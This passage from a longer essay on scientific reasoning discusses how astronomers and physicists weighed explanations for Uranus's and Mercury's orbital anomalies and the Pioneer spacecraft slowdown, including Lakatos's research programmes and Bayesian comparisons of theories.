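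If the assistant had not washed the trays, the grower might have noticed that the soil in one of them was full of unsprouted seeds. One commenter on the same post objected that the more things people measure, the more of them will appear connected by chance. So an explanation found this way still needs a test. The grower can put a few leftover seeds from each packet on damp paper and see whether those from one packet fail to sprout.

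## Two planets off course: Uranus and Mercury

In the nineteenth century astronomers predicted the positions of the planets from Newton's law of gravitation, by which any two bodies attract each other with a force inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. They also needed auxiliary assumptions, above all about which bodies were in the solar system and what their masses were. The predictions were excellent for most planets but kept failing for Uranus and Mercury. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet to explain each failure, correctly for Uranus but incorrectly for Mercury.

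### Uranus

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Astronomers later realised that earlier observers had recorded it 17 times as a star, which gave them positions going back to 1690. Alexis Bouvard, who compiled tables of the planet's motion, could not reconcile the old positions with the new ones, even after allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. He blamed the old observations, but soon after he published his tables, new observations disagreed with the tables too. Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, puts the discrepancy at 50 to 100 arcseconds by the 1840s. That is at most about a twentieth of the width of the full moon, but it was far more than the errors of observation.

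Astronomers had several other explanations. A comet might have struck Uranus around the time of its discovery, but a collision would have changed the orbit only once, and the discrepancy kept changing. Uranus might have had a massive moon or been moving through a medium that slowed it down, but neither idea fitted a record more than a century long. Gravity might also not follow Newton's law so far from the sun, but Le Verrier would consider this only as a last resort. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, quotes him as reasoning that people had blamed the law for unexplained irregularities before, and closer study had always shown that the law held.

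That left an unseen planet beyond Uranus, and Le Verrier had to work out where it was from its effect on Uranus. An outer planet pulls Uranus forward as Uranus catches up and pulls it back after Uranus has passed, so the date when the pull reversed was the date when the two were in line. The distance was harder to find, because a heavy planet far away disturbs Uranus about as much as a lighter one closer in. Uranus's own undisturbed orbit was also uncertain. Le Verrier began by assuming that the new planet was twice as far from the sun as Uranus, based on the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the distances of the known planets. He then looked for the orbit and mass that left the smallest differences between Uranus's calculated and observed positions.

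In June 1846 Le Verrier published a position with an estimated error of about 10 degrees, and on 31 August an improved one. Few astronomers wanted to look. On 23 September Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory, received a letter from Le Verrier telling him where to point the telescope. That night Galle read out star positions while a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a new chart, until they came to one that was not on it. By the next night the object had moved. The planet, later named Neptune, was 52 arcminutes from the predicted longitude, or a little under one degree. A random guess along the zodiac would come that close about once in 208 tries, so the prediction scores nearly 8 bits on the measure of elimination used for the lettuce cabinet.

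John Couch Adams, a Cambridge mathematician, had made similar calculations but had not published them, and his predictions spanned 20 degrees. James Challis, who was searching from Cambridge, recorded Neptune twice in August but did not recognise it because he had not finished comparing his lists.

Galle's success did not confirm everything Le Verrier had calculated. Le Verrier had put the planet's average distance from the sun at 36.15 times the earth's, and allowed for anything between 35.04 and 37.90. The true figure is 30.1. He calculated a period of 217 years instead of 165, and a mass about twice the true value. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a "happy accident". Le Verrier replied that he had placed Neptune a little too far away and made it a little too heavy, so the two errors cancelled, but nothing could have compensated for a wrong direction. This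 is a good reply, because Galle had tested the direction. His success supported only the parts of the explanation on which the direction depended.

### Mercury

Mercury orbits the sun in an ellipse, and its perihelion is the point nearest the sun. The pull of the other planets slowly turns the ellipse, so the perihelion advances. In 1859 Le Verrier calculated that it should advance by 526.7 arcseconds a century. He compared this with 21 observations of transits, when Mercury crosses the face of the sun and astronomers can time it very precisely. *On the first determination of Mercury's perihelion advance* (2011) reports that the November transits needed only small corrections, but the May transits needed larger ones, which grew with time. When he added 38 arcseconds a century to the advance, every transit agreed with the calculation to within a second.

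At that rate the orbit takes more than 9,000 years to turn by one extra degree. But the discrepancy was real, and in 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb used more observations and raised the estimate to about 43 arcseconds. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) reports that a later analysis by Gerald Clemence gave 42.56 arcseconds, with an uncertainty of 0.94.

Le Verrier first considered whether Venus might be a tenth heavier than astronomers thought, which would have been enough to explain Mercury's motion. But a Venus that heavy would also make the tilt of the earth's axis change faster than astronomers observed. He concluded that some unknown body, probably a planet closer to the sun, was acting on Mercury.

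That December, a country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault wrote to Le Verrier that he had seen a dark spot cross the sun on 26 March. Le Verrier visited him unannounced, inspected his instruments, questioned him closely and was convinced. He used the doctor's report to calculate an orbit for the planet, which he called Vulcan. The orbit's radius was 0.14 times that of the earth's orbit, which implies a year of about 20 days, and its tilt was about 12 degrees. He estimated the planet's mass at about a seventeenth of Mercury's.

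A planet with such a short year should often cross the sun and should be visible beside it during total eclipses. Observers reported many sightings, but none were confirmed. In 1901 the astronomer Charles Perrine photographed an eclipse from Sumatra and found nothing inside Mercury's orbit brighter than roughly the faintest stars most people can see with the naked eye. Photographs of later eclipses extended this limit to objects about 16 times fainter. *A Search for Vulcanoids with the STEREO Heliospheric Imager* (2013) quotes Perrine's conclusion that the cause "must be sought elsewhere". According to *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014), a few critics of Einstein were still promoting Vulcan after 1915.

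Even if Vulcan had existed, it would not have explained the discrepancy. Pogossian (2022), in *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion*, simulated the solar system over a thousand years with Vulcan included. With a seventeenth of Mercury's mass, in the most favourable stable orbit, Vulcan added only 1.6 arcseconds a century to the shift in Mercury's perihelion. To add all 43 arcseconds, it would have needed about 1.6 times Mercury's mass, and people would have seen it as easily as they see Mercury.

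Vulcan was therefore a precise but false explanation. Le Verrier had specified its distance, period, tilt and mass, and had found a witness. These details helped astronomers refute the explanation, because they knew where to look and how bright the planet should be. The details also made the explanation less probable to begin with, as they do for any precise explanation.

### Other ways to turn an orbit

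Le Verrier had also suggested that a ring of small bodies might be responsible, each too small to be noticed individually. Such a ring was harder to rule out than a single planet, but modern searches have ruled it out. Pogossian cites a study of spacecraft images that found no body wider than 5.7 kilometres between Mercury and the sun, and estimated that at most 76 are wider than one kilometre. Even if all 76 were 5.7 kilometres wide and as dense as Mercury, their total mass would be less than a ten-millionth of what Vulcan needed.

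The sun's shape was another possible explanation. If the sun bulges at the equator, its pull differs slightly from that of a perfect sphere, and this would also make Mercury's orbit turn. The effect is real but far too small. In the table that Berche and Medina reproduce, the flattening of the sun contributes 0.01 arcseconds a century.

In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall, in *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury*, tried changing the law of gravity. In Newton's law the force falls off as the distance to the power 2. If the power is slightly larger, 2 + δ, a planet's orbit turns by about 180 × δ degrees per revolution. Mercury orbits the Sun 415 times a century, so a power of 2.00000016 gives the missing 43 arcseconds.

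Hall chose the power to fit Mercury, but it had to apply to everything else too. Berche and Medina write that it spoiled the agreement for the other planets, but the figures available at the time do not clearly show this. Hall's power implies an extra advance of about 10 arcseconds a century for the earth and between 5 and 6 for Mars, and astronomers then reported 11 and 9, though with large uncertainties. The moon was a better test because it goes round the earth more than 1,300 times a century, so its orbit should have turned by an extra 139 arcseconds in that time. Ernest Brown's calculations of the moon's motion, published in 1903, ruled out an effect of that size.

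In *Das Zodiakallicht und die empirischen Glieder in der Bewegung der innern Planeten* (1907), the German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger proposed that dust was massive enough to disturb Mercury. This dust reflects sunlight, producing a faint glow called the zodiacal light that is visible on clear nights along the path of the planets. Seeliger could adjust the dust's density in different regions to fit the motions of the inner planets, which made his explanation difficult to refute from those motions alone. But in 1919 Harold Jeffreys argued that dust as dense as Seeliger needed would reflect enough sunlight to make the zodiacal light much brighter than it is.

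The Vulcan, ring and dust hypotheses added matter while keeping Newton's law, whereas Hall proposed changing the law instead. All four hypotheses could be made to fit the motion of Mercury's perihelion, so investigators used other evidence to rule each one out.

### Einstein's 43 arcseconds

On 18 November 1915 Albert Einstein told the Prussian Academy of Sciences that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, accounted for the discrepancy. In this theory an orbit turns slightly even if the planet and the sun are the only bodies present. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, translate the paper, in which Einstein gives the angle per orbit, in radians, as

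ε = 24π³a² / (T²c²(1 − e²)).

Here a is half the length of the ellipse, T is the time the planet takes to complete an orbit, e measures how elongated the ellipse is, and c is the speed of light. Astronomers and physicists had measured all four for other purposes, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. For Mercury the formula gives about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, which is 43 arcseconds over 415 orbits. Einstein compared this with an observed discrepancy of 45 arcseconds, give or take 5.

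Einstein's formula did less well for the earth and Mars. It predicted that their perihelia would advance by 4 and 1 arcseconds a century, whereas the reported figures were 11 and 9. Hall's discredited exponent came closer. Einstein replied that the two orbits are so nearly circular that nobody could locate their perihelia reliably. He was right, but he was also dismissing observations that disagreed with him, and he left the final judgment to the astronomers.

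In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso had already calculated the advance from an earlier version of the theory and got only 18 arcseconds. They considered whether the sun's rotation might supply the rest, but its effect was much too small and in the wrong direction. Einstein did not publish the result, and he kept working on the theory for two more years. Janssen and Renn consider this perfectly rational, though they add that it seems to make the exact agreement of 1915 less important. The agreement may still matter because a theory yielding 18 arcseconds left 25 for something else to explain, such as Seeliger's dust, while a theory yielding 43 left none.

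People also had reason to discount the success with Mercury because Einstein already knew the number his theory had to match. He later gave the figure of 18 arcseconds as one of his reasons for abandoning the earlier theory, so Mercury had some influence on which theory he ended up with. But he could not have tuned the new equations to produce 43. British physicists noticed the result, but Earman and Glymour (1980) find no evidence that many of them became more favorable to general relativity before Eddington's eclipse observations of 1919, which tested a prediction about something nobody had yet measured.

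### Ad hoc changes and research programmes

Vulcan was no more an ad hoc addition to Newton's theory than Neptune was. An ad hoc change has no testable consequences of its own, and Vulcan had plenty, as did Hall's power and Seeliger's dust. The Einstein Papers Project's *Anti-Relativity Company* does call Seeliger's arguments ad hoc, but it is contrasting them with a derivation from first principles, not calling them untestable. An explanation devised to fit one result may still make predictions about others. The hidden-matter explanation would have become ad hoc if its defenders had answered every failed search by making the bodies smaller and darker, until no search could detect them.

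The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that a single change to a theory should not be judged on its own. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he imagines a physicist who finds a planet straying from its Newtonian path. The physicist proposes that an unseen planet is responsible. When a larger telescope fails to find it, he proposes that a cloud of dust is hiding it. When a satellite fails to find the cloud, he proposes that a magnetic field has disturbed the satellite's instruments. Each proposal is testable and each test fails, but nobody considers Newton's theory refuted. If any of the searches had succeeded, people would have celebrated the result as another victory for the theory.

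Lakatos therefore judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. The theories share a hard core that supporters do not give up, such as Newton's laws, but differ in their auxiliary assumptions. A programme is progressive if its changes predict new facts and some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes only accommodate known results or predict new facts that nobody finds. By this standard, the Newtonian programme was progressing in 1846, when Le Verrier's change led to the discovery of Neptune. It was degenerating over Mercury by the 1900s, after half a century of unsuccessful searches.

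This describes the two cases well, but it relies on knowing how they ended. In 1859 an astronomer would have seen the same law, the same kind of failure, and the same man proposing the same kind of cause. If anything, the success with Neptune made Vulcan more believable.

An astronomer at the time could have noticed that Uranus's errors contained more information than Mercury's. Uranus's errors grew, shrank and grew again over the decades, in a pattern that helped show when Uranus had passed the unseen planet. Mercury's discrepancy was a steady drift, described by a single number. Many combinations of mass and distance would produce that drift, and none of them implies where on its orbit the planet should be on a given night. In Pogossian's simulations, Vulcan's starting position made almost no difference to the drift. So Le Verrier could calculate from Uranus where Galle should look for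 Neptune, but he had to take Vulcan's orbit from Lescarbault. Failing to find Neptune in the predicted place would have counted against the hypothesis at once, while a failed search for Vulcan could always have been bad luck, because Vulcan could be anywhere near the sun.

An astronomer who noticed this in 1859 would have known that the hidden-planet hypothesis was harder to test for Mercury than for Uranus, but could not have inferred that the planet did not exist. Lakatos's standard would not have helped, because he set no time limit for abandoning a degenerating programme. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit the standard gives no advice. Lakatos accepted that a person may reasonably stick to a degenerating programme, as long as they admit how badly it is doing.

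### What an exact prediction was worth

Einstein's theory and a law like Hall's could both explain Mercury's perihelion. Most people feel that Einstein's success was more impressive because his theory could not have fit any other value. The astronomer William Jefferys and the statistician James Berger quantified this difference in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (1992).

Jefferys and Berger compared Einstein's theory with a version of Newton's that has an adjustable term, which lets it produce any advance. They took the measured excess to be 41.6 arcseconds, with an uncertainty of 2, and Einstein's prediction to be 42.9. Someone who holds the adjustable theory cannot predict a particular value before the measurement, so he has to spread his expectations over many values. Jefferys and Berger represented those expectations with a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of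 50 arcseconds, which puts about two thirds of the probability between −50 and +50.

We can now ask how probable each theory made the result that astronomers obtained, per arcsecond of the scale. Einstein's theory concentrates its probability around 42.9, spread only by the error of measurement, and this gives 0.161 at 41.6. The adjustable theory spreads the same total over a far wider range and gives 0.0056. The ratio is

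0.161 / 0.0056 ≈ 28.6 (before rounding).

By Bayes' theorem, the measurement multiplies the odds in favour of Einstein's theory by 28.6, even though the adjustable theory can fit the data perfectly when its term is set to 41.6 and Einstein's misses by 1.3. If the two theories were equally probable beforehand, Einstein's now has a probability of about 97%.

No other width for the bell curve would help the adjustable theory much, so Jefferys and Berger did not get their result by picking a width that favours Einstein. With the width that most favours the adjustable theory, the ratio is still 27.8. They also allowed any curve that is symmetrical about zero and never rises as it moves away from zero, and the ratio cannot then fall below about 15. A lower ratio would require centring the expectations near 43, and nobody had a reason to do that before seeing the data.

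In 1898 the German schoolteacher Paul Gerber published a formula that gives the right advance for Mercury. He based it on the idea that gravity travels at the speed of light, but he also introduced a factor of three. The Einstein Papers Project's editors could find no clear reason for that factor except that it led to the correct result. On its face, Gerber's formula was as precise as Einstein's. To compare them fairly, we should also count the formulas he could have reached with a factor of one, two or six, just as we counted every part the gremlin could have broken.

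The figure of 28.6 determines how far the odds should move, but people may start with different odds. A British physicist who in 1915 gave general relativity a 1% chance and the adjustable theory 99% should have raised general relativity's chance to about 22%. That was high enough to take the theory seriously, but it was still reasonable to wait for the eclipse results before accepting it.

### Dividing the blame

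The philosopher Jon Dorling argued in 1979 that Bayes' theorem can answer Duhem's objection by dividing the blame for a failed prediction between the theory and its auxiliary assumptions. In his example, Newton's theory, combined with the assumption that tides have no appreciable effect on the moon's motion, failed to predict that motion correctly. He gave the theory an initial probability of 90% and the assumption 60%. After the failed prediction, the theory's probability was still about 90%, but the assumption's had fallen to 0.3%.

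We can use the same numbers for Uranus, where the assumption is that the list of planets is complete. The law and this assumption can each be true or false, which gives four combinations. We treat the two as independent and multiply each combination's starting probability by the chance that it would produce the errors astronomers saw. That chance is zero if the law is right and the list is complete. If there is an unseen planet, we put it at 5%, since such a planet could have disturbed Uranus in many other ways. If the list is complete and the law is wrong, we put it at 0.1%, because few changes to the law would disturb Uranus in just this way and leave the other planets alone.

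| Newton's law | List of planets | Starting probability | Chance of the errors seen | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Complete | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Incomplete | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 89.7% |
| Wrong | Complete | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.3% |
| Wrong | Incomplete | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 10.0% |

The probability of Newton's law ends at 89.7%, almost where it began, because the errors were nearly as probable if the law was right as if it was wrong. The probability that the list of known planets is complete falls from 60% to 0.3%, because the errors were very improbable without an unseen planet. So Le Verrier's refusal to blame the law was reasonable if he held beliefs like these.

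For Mercury, we can start from the same table and add the failed searches. If they had a 1% chance of missing whatever matter was responsible, we multiply both rows with an incomplete list by 0.01, and the probability of Newton's law falls to 69%. If the chance of missing it was only 0.1%, the probability falls to 22%. So an astronomer could reasonably have still trusted Newton in 1909 if he thought that eclipse photographs were a poor way to find dust.

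The least reliable number in the table is the 0.1% chance that Mercury's orbit would turn as it does if Newton's law is wrong and there is no hidden matter. That estimate has to account for every alternative to the law, including those nobody had thought of. In November 1915 one such alternative, general relativity, was shown to imply the correct advance. If that raises the figure from 0.1% to 10%, the probability of Newton's law drops from 69% to 3%, even with searches that had a 1% chance of missing the matter. The drop involves no new observations of Mercury; the original estimate was too low because it left out this alternative.

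Critics usually object that Dorling chose his starting probabilities, and that other choices would put the blame on a different assumption. Take an astronomer in 1845 who is 99% sure that the list of planets is complete and only 60% sure of Newton's law. With the same chances as before, the errors in Uranus's predicted motion reduce his confidence in the law to 33%, so he blames the law. Mayo has objected along these lines. She holds that a severe test, not their prior beliefs, entitles investigators to blame an assumption.

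A Bayesian can reply that people who start with different opinions should converge as evidence arrives. Le Verrier had allowed an error of 10 degrees either way, which covers an eighteenth of the zodiac. The planet was about 18 times as likely to turn up within a degree of his prediction if his calculation was sound as it was if the calculation was worthless. Galle's discovery also eliminates the rows in which the list of known planets was complete. The believer's confidence in Newton then rises from 90% to 99%, and the doubter's from 33% to 96%.

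The reply works here because Galle ran the kind of test Mayo asks for, one that a worthless calculation would very probably have failed. But the reply is limited, because the figures of 99% and 96% depend on the assumption that a wrong law would have made Le Verrier's calculation worthless. A law that was only slightly wrong would have sent Galle to the same part of the sky. Newton's law was slightly wrong, but the error was too small to matter for Uranus, so finding Neptune could not have revealed it.

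## The unexplained slowing of the Pioneer spacecraft

NASA launched Pioneer 10 in 1972 and Pioneer 11 in 1973. Both flew past Jupiter, and Pioneer 11 also flew past Saturn, before heading out of the solar system in roughly opposite directions. The sun's gravity slowed them, but they lost speed slightly faster than gravity could explain. As with Uranus and Mercury, investigators had to decide whether they had overlooked an ordinary cause or had the wrong law of gravity. Most now think the cause was heat from the spacecraft. Physicists suggested this early on, but took almost twenty years to make the explanation precise enough to test properly.

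### A drift in the radio signal

Engineers tracked the Pioneers by radio. A station on earth sent a signal, and the spacecraft sent it back at a fixed multiple of the frequency it had received. The engineers calculated the spacecraft's speed from the Doppler effect, the change in frequency that motion causes. They compared this with the speed they expected from the gravity of the sun and planets, the pressure of sunlight and the firing of the thrusters. The measured speed slowly drifted from the expected speed, as though something were pulling both spacecraft towards the sun.

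Anderson, Lau and colleagues give this acceleration as (8.74 ± 1.33) × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s² in *Search for a Standard Explanation of the Pioneer Anomaly*. Over a year, it would slow a spacecraft by less than 3 centimetres per second and leave it about 435 kilometres short of its expected position. In that time, Pioneer 10 travelled almost 400 million kilometres. Engineers could detect such a small effect because the Pioneers kept steady by spinning. Voyager 1 and 2 used thrusters to stay steady, which disturbed their paths too much for a comparison.

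### The suspects

Space navigators tended to suspect a gas leak, while space physicists tended to suspect heat. Leaks had pushed other spacecraft about this hard. Anderson's team pointed out that the acceleration barely changed for years, even when the thrusters fired, and was about the same on both spacecraft. A leak should also have changed the spin more than they observed, unless the gas escaped along the spin axis. Scheffer, in *Conventional Forces can Explain the Anomalous Acceleration of Pioneer 10*, replies that two spacecraft built to the same design might leak in the same way. That would be an odd coincidence, but nothing ruled it out.

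Other proposed causes lay outside the spacecraft. Bertolami, Francisco and colleagues (2008), in *Thermal Analysis of the Pioneer Anomaly*, report that dust could produce enough drag to explain the slowing only if it were at least 100,000 times denser than the dust between the planets. The Kuiper belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, would need about 100 times its accepted mass for its gravity to explain the slowing.

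Some physicists proposed that gravity behaves differently far from the sun. Like the altered law that Hall proposed for Mercury, such a change would affect other bodies too. Feldman and Anderson (2015), in *On the Possible Onset of the Pioneer Anomaly*, doubt that heat is the main cause, but they accept that an extra pull on everything in the solar system would conflict with the planets' observed motions.

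There might also have been no extra force, because engineers had measured a frequency and only inferred an acceleration from it. *Testing Theories of Gravity with Planetary Ephemerides* (2023) describes a proposal by Sergei Kopeikin that the expansion of the universe makes radio signals drift relative to atomic clocks on Earth. If so, the planets would move exactly as expected, so their orbits could not rule out his proposal.

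### How heat pushes a spacecraft

Heat radiation carries momentum, so a spacecraft that gives off more of it on one side recoils the other way. The force equals the excess power divided by the speed of light, c. For a spacecraft of mass m and an acceleration a, the power needed is

P = mac = 241 kg × 8.74 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s² × 3.00 × 10⁸ m/s ≈ 63 watts.

Each Pioneer gave off more than 2,000 watts of heat. Nearly all of it came from four generators on long booms, which made electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium. If the spacecraft radiated this heat unevenly, an imbalance of about 3% would be enough to explain the slowing.

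Because the spacecraft was spinning, the pushes from heat that left sideways cancelled out, and only heat leaving along the spin axis had a lasting effect. At one end of this axis was a dish antenna 2.74 metres wide. It faced the earth, which from far away was roughly the direction of the sun. The electronics were in a compartment behind the antenna. Scheffer compares this to a 60-watt bulb 4 centimetres behind a 25-centimetre pie dish. The antenna blocked the compartment's heat on the sunward side, so most of it escaped the other way and pushed the spacecraft towards the sun. The back of the antenna also reflected some of the generators' heat away from the sun.

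### The heat model that failed

Uneven heat was suspected as a cause from the start. *Theoretical Motivation for Gravitation Experiments on Ultra-Low Energy Antiprotons and Antihydrogen*, a 1994 paper, mentions it but adds that it could hardly account for the whole effect. In 1999 Jonathan Katz proposed that the antenna was reflecting heat from the generators, and Edward Murphy proposed that heat from the electronics was escaping through the louvers, shutters on the side facing away from the sun. Anderson's team replied that the antenna was almost edge-on to the generators and that the louvers had already closed.

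Anderson and colleagues' best evidence against the heat explanation was that the acceleration did not seem to fade. They calculated that the electronics inside Pioneer 10 gave off about 73 watts of heat at the start of 1987, but only 57 by the middle of 1998. If this heat was responsible, the acceleration should have fallen by more than a fifth, but the tracking data showed a change of about 2%. They concluded that the data did not support any heat model proposed so far, although they still considered heat perhaps the best candidate among causes on board. Their conclusion was reasonable because someone had finally made the heat explanation precise enough to test, and it had failed the test.

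But the test relied on the acceleration being constant, which was less certain than it seemed. Scheffer compared three analyses of the same period. Two computer programs used by Anderson's team gave falls of 2% and 4%, while an independent analysis by Craig Markwardt implied about 11%. These differences were much larger than the reported errors of each analysis.

Anderson's team had also argued that heat could leave through the compartment's insulated sides, because the outer layer of the insulation radiates well. Scheffer pointed out that this layer is far colder than the inside, so the insulation lets out only about a hundredth of the heat that a perfect radiator at the inside temperature would. Most of the heat therefore had to leave through the louvers, even when they were closed.

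Scheffer's model matched the acceleration to within 10%, but it predicted a faster decline than the three analyses found on average. Scheffer considered it enough to show that the available heat could provide the necessary force, because a smaller force would be easy to explain. That made heat a plausible cause, but a model that can accommodate any smaller force is not very precise.

### Thirty years of data

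In 2005, Turyshev, Nieto and Anderson, in *A Route to Understanding of the Pioneer Anomaly*, proposed analysing the full 30 years of data instead of the 11.5 years that Anderson's team had used. The plutonium's heat halves every 87.74 years, so over 30 years it should fall by

1 − 2^(−30/87.74) ≈ 21%.

They wrote that a matching fall in the acceleration would be the strongest evidence that heat was the cause. They also hoped to find the direction of the acceleration. An acceleration towards the sun would suggest new physics, one towards the earth would suggest a problem with clocks, and one opposing the spacecraft's motion would suggest drag. An acceleration along the spin axis would mean the cause was probably on board.

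The records needed for this were nearly lost. Toth (2006), in *Pioneer 10/11 Telemetry Explanatory Almanac*, explains that the raw telemetry, which included the spacecraft's readings of its own temperatures and power supply, was to be destroyed after seven years. An earlier preservation effort had copied the tapes to more durable disks. The paper documents needed to interpret the readings were also to be destroyed, and Toth was told that most survived only because nobody had a budget to destroy them.

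While this work was under way, Bertolami's team made a rough estimate in 2008 by representing the spacecraft's hot surfaces as a few points. By this estimate, heat was a major cause, accounting for 35% to 67% of the anomaly, but a second cause could be just as large. In *The Contribution of Thermal Effects to the Acceleration of the Deep-Space Pioneer* (2012), the same team improved its model by treating reflections better. Its central estimates of the thermal acceleration fall from 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s² in 1980 to 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ in 1998, equivalent to halving about every 29 years.

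The tracking data gave a similar rate. Turyshev, Toth and colleagues (2011), in *Support for temporally varying behavior of the Pioneer anomaly*, analysed 23 years of data from Pioneer 10 and almost 11 years from Pioneer 11. An acceleration that halves about every 27 years fitted the data better than a constant one. It reduced the typical error from 3.67 to 2.06 thousandths of a hertz for Pioneer 11, but only from 4.98 to 4.58 for Pioneer 10.

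At that rate the acceleration would fall by more than half in 30 years, rather than by the 21% predicted in 2005. That prediction was too low because it accounted only for the decay of the plutonium. The electricity supply declined faster because the parts that converted heat to electricity were wearing out. Including this decline was not an ad hoc change, since the telemetry recorded the electrical power. Anderson's team had already reported that it fell from 97 watts in 1987 to 68 in 1998, halving about every 22 years. A force that comes partly from the electronics and partly from the generators should therefore halve in between 22 and 88 years, and 27 is within that range.

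### Two estimates of the same force

In *Support for the thermal origin of the Pioneer anomaly* (2012), Turyshev, Toth and colleagues then calculated how much force the heat should produce. They entered the spacecraft's shape into a computer by hand from old blueprints, dividing its surface into about 3,300 elements. They used the telemetry to work out how much power each part consumed, then calculated how hot each surface would get and where its heat would go. The model's generator temperatures were within 2 degrees of the recorded ones.

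The force in the model came from two sources, so they could write the acceleration as

a = (η₁Q₁ + η₂Q₂) / mc.

Q₁ is the heat from the generators, Q₂ is the heat from the electronics, and η₁ and η₂ are the fractions of each that act as thrust. The heat model gave η₁ = 0.0104 and η₂ = 0.406. The team separately found the values that best fitted the Doppler data, which were η₁ = 0.0144 and η₂ = 0.480.

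In 1998, the generators gave off roughly 2,030 watts and the electronics roughly 57. With these figures, the values from the heat model give 21 + 23 = 44 watts of thrust, while those from the Doppler data give 29 + 27 = 56 watts. The heat model therefore accounts for about 80% of the force.

The remaining fifth of the anomaly was within the uncertainty of the heat model, which was about 26%. Most of that uncertainty came from the paint on the generators, because nobody knew how years of sunlight had affected it. Turyshev and colleagues concluded that no statistically significant anomaly remained. This is a weaker claim than saying heat explains the whole anomaly, because the model was too uncertain to reveal a second force a tenth as large.

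The Doppler data determined the total force much more precisely than how it was divided between the generators and the electronics. The data fitted almost equally well if the generators contributed nothing and 89% of the electronics' heat acted as thrust. But the electronics would have had to emit their heat almost as a beam, and the heat model shows that they did not.

Modenini and Tortora (2013), in *Pioneer 10 and 11 orbit determination analysis shows no discrepancy*, built their own heat model at the University of Bologna and applied it to both spacecraft. Without adjusting the heat force to fit the tracking data, they matched the data about as well as with a constant acceleration chosen to fit. Adding a constant acceleration to the heat force did not improve the match. The remaining acceleration pointed towards the sun for Pioneer 10 but away from it for Pioneer 11, so there was no sign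 of another force common to both. They used the same telemetry and orbit software as Turyshev's team, so an error in either could have affected both results.

In *High precision thermal modeling of complex systems*, Rievers and Lämmerzahl (2011), working in Bremen, found that heat probably explained Pioneer 10's acceleration but not the Rosetta spacecraft's unexpected change of speed as it flew past the Earth. This makes the Pioneer result more convincing, because a detailed heat model does not explain every anomaly.

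### What each agreement excluded

The size of the anomaly alone would not have settled whether the heat model or Kopeikin's proposal was correct. In Kopeikin's proposal, the apparent acceleration is the expansion rate of the universe multiplied by the speed of light. With a typical expansion rate, this comes to about 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s², or 78% of the anomaly, which is close to the heat model's 80%.

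| Explanation | Size | Direction | Change over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven heat | About 80% of the anomaly | Along the spin axis | Fades with the power supply |
| Gas leak | Could match | Any, including along the spin axis | No particular pattern |
| Drag from dust | Far too small | Against the motion | Depends on the dust |
| New law of gravity | Adjustable | Towards the sun | Depends on the law |
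| Cosmic expansion | About 78% of the anomaly | Seems to point to the earth | None |
| **What the data showed** | 8.74 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s² | Near the spin axis, but the sun and earth were too close to it to exclude | Halves about every 27 years |

The change in the acceleration over time distinguishes heat from cosmic expansion, because the universe's expansion rate does not change noticeably in 20 years. The direction of the acceleration was less useful than hoped in the 2005 proposal. Turyshev and colleagues could exclude an acceleration along the line of motion, which ruled out drag, but the spacecraft were too far away for them to distinguish the directions of the sun, the earth and the spin axis. Excluding one of four directions counts as only 0.4 bits on the measure of elimination used for the lettuce cabinet. A new law of gravity might also produce a force that fades as the spacecraft move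 away from the sun, so the motions of the planets are better evidence against it than the change over time.

No single feature of the slowing rules out a gas leak, but a leak would need to have the right strength, point along the spin axis and fade at the right rate on both spacecraft. These conditions are independent, so their probabilities multiply. If strength, direction and rate of fading each had a one in ten chance of matching, a leak on one spacecraft would match all three only once in a thousand times. Heat explains all three without coincidence, because the design of the spacecraft and the decline of its power supply determine them.

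### The 2015 dissent

John Anderson, who had led the original team, was not convinced. Feldman and Anderson put the share of the anomaly due to heat at 12.1% ± 5.7%. This was not a new measurement. They averaged the original team's 2002 estimate of 6% ± 6% with the 2012 result, giving more weight to the estimate with the smaller error. We can reproduce their figure by taking the 2012 result as 80% ± 20%:

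(6/6² + 80/20²) / (1/6² + 1/20²) ≈ 12.1.

An average like this makes sense if two estimates differ only by chance. These are about 3.5 standard deviations apart, so at least one is probably wrong, and averaging them does not correct the error. The 2002 estimate dominates the result because its stated uncertainty is small, but it came from a much simpler model of the spacecraft. Feldman and Anderson defend that model by pointing out that it worked for the Cassini spacecraft's flyby of Saturn's moon Rhea. But Turyshev had helped produce the 2002 estimate before leading the work that replaced it.

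Feldman and Anderson also suggested that the anomaly's decline might come from an error in the calculated pressure of sunlight, which weakens as a spacecraft moves away from the sun. This pressure gave Pioneer 10 an outward acceleration of between 4 and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s² in 1980 and less than 0.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ by 1998. The anomaly fell by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ over the same period, so an error could explain the decline only if the true pressure was about three quarters lower than engineers calculated. Anderson's team had earlier confirmed its model of the pressure to within 5%. The antenna's white paint may have darkened since then, but by Modenini and Tortora's figures, even a perfectly black antenna would have reduced the pressure by only about 40%.

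They also had doubts because early results seemed to show that the anomaly on Pioneer 11 began suddenly when the spacecraft passed Saturn in 1979. But before Saturn, the pressure of sunlight was about ten times as strong as the force from heat. The 2011 analysis put the acceleration in that period at (4.6 ± 11.8) × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s², which is consistent with either no anomaly or the full anomaly.

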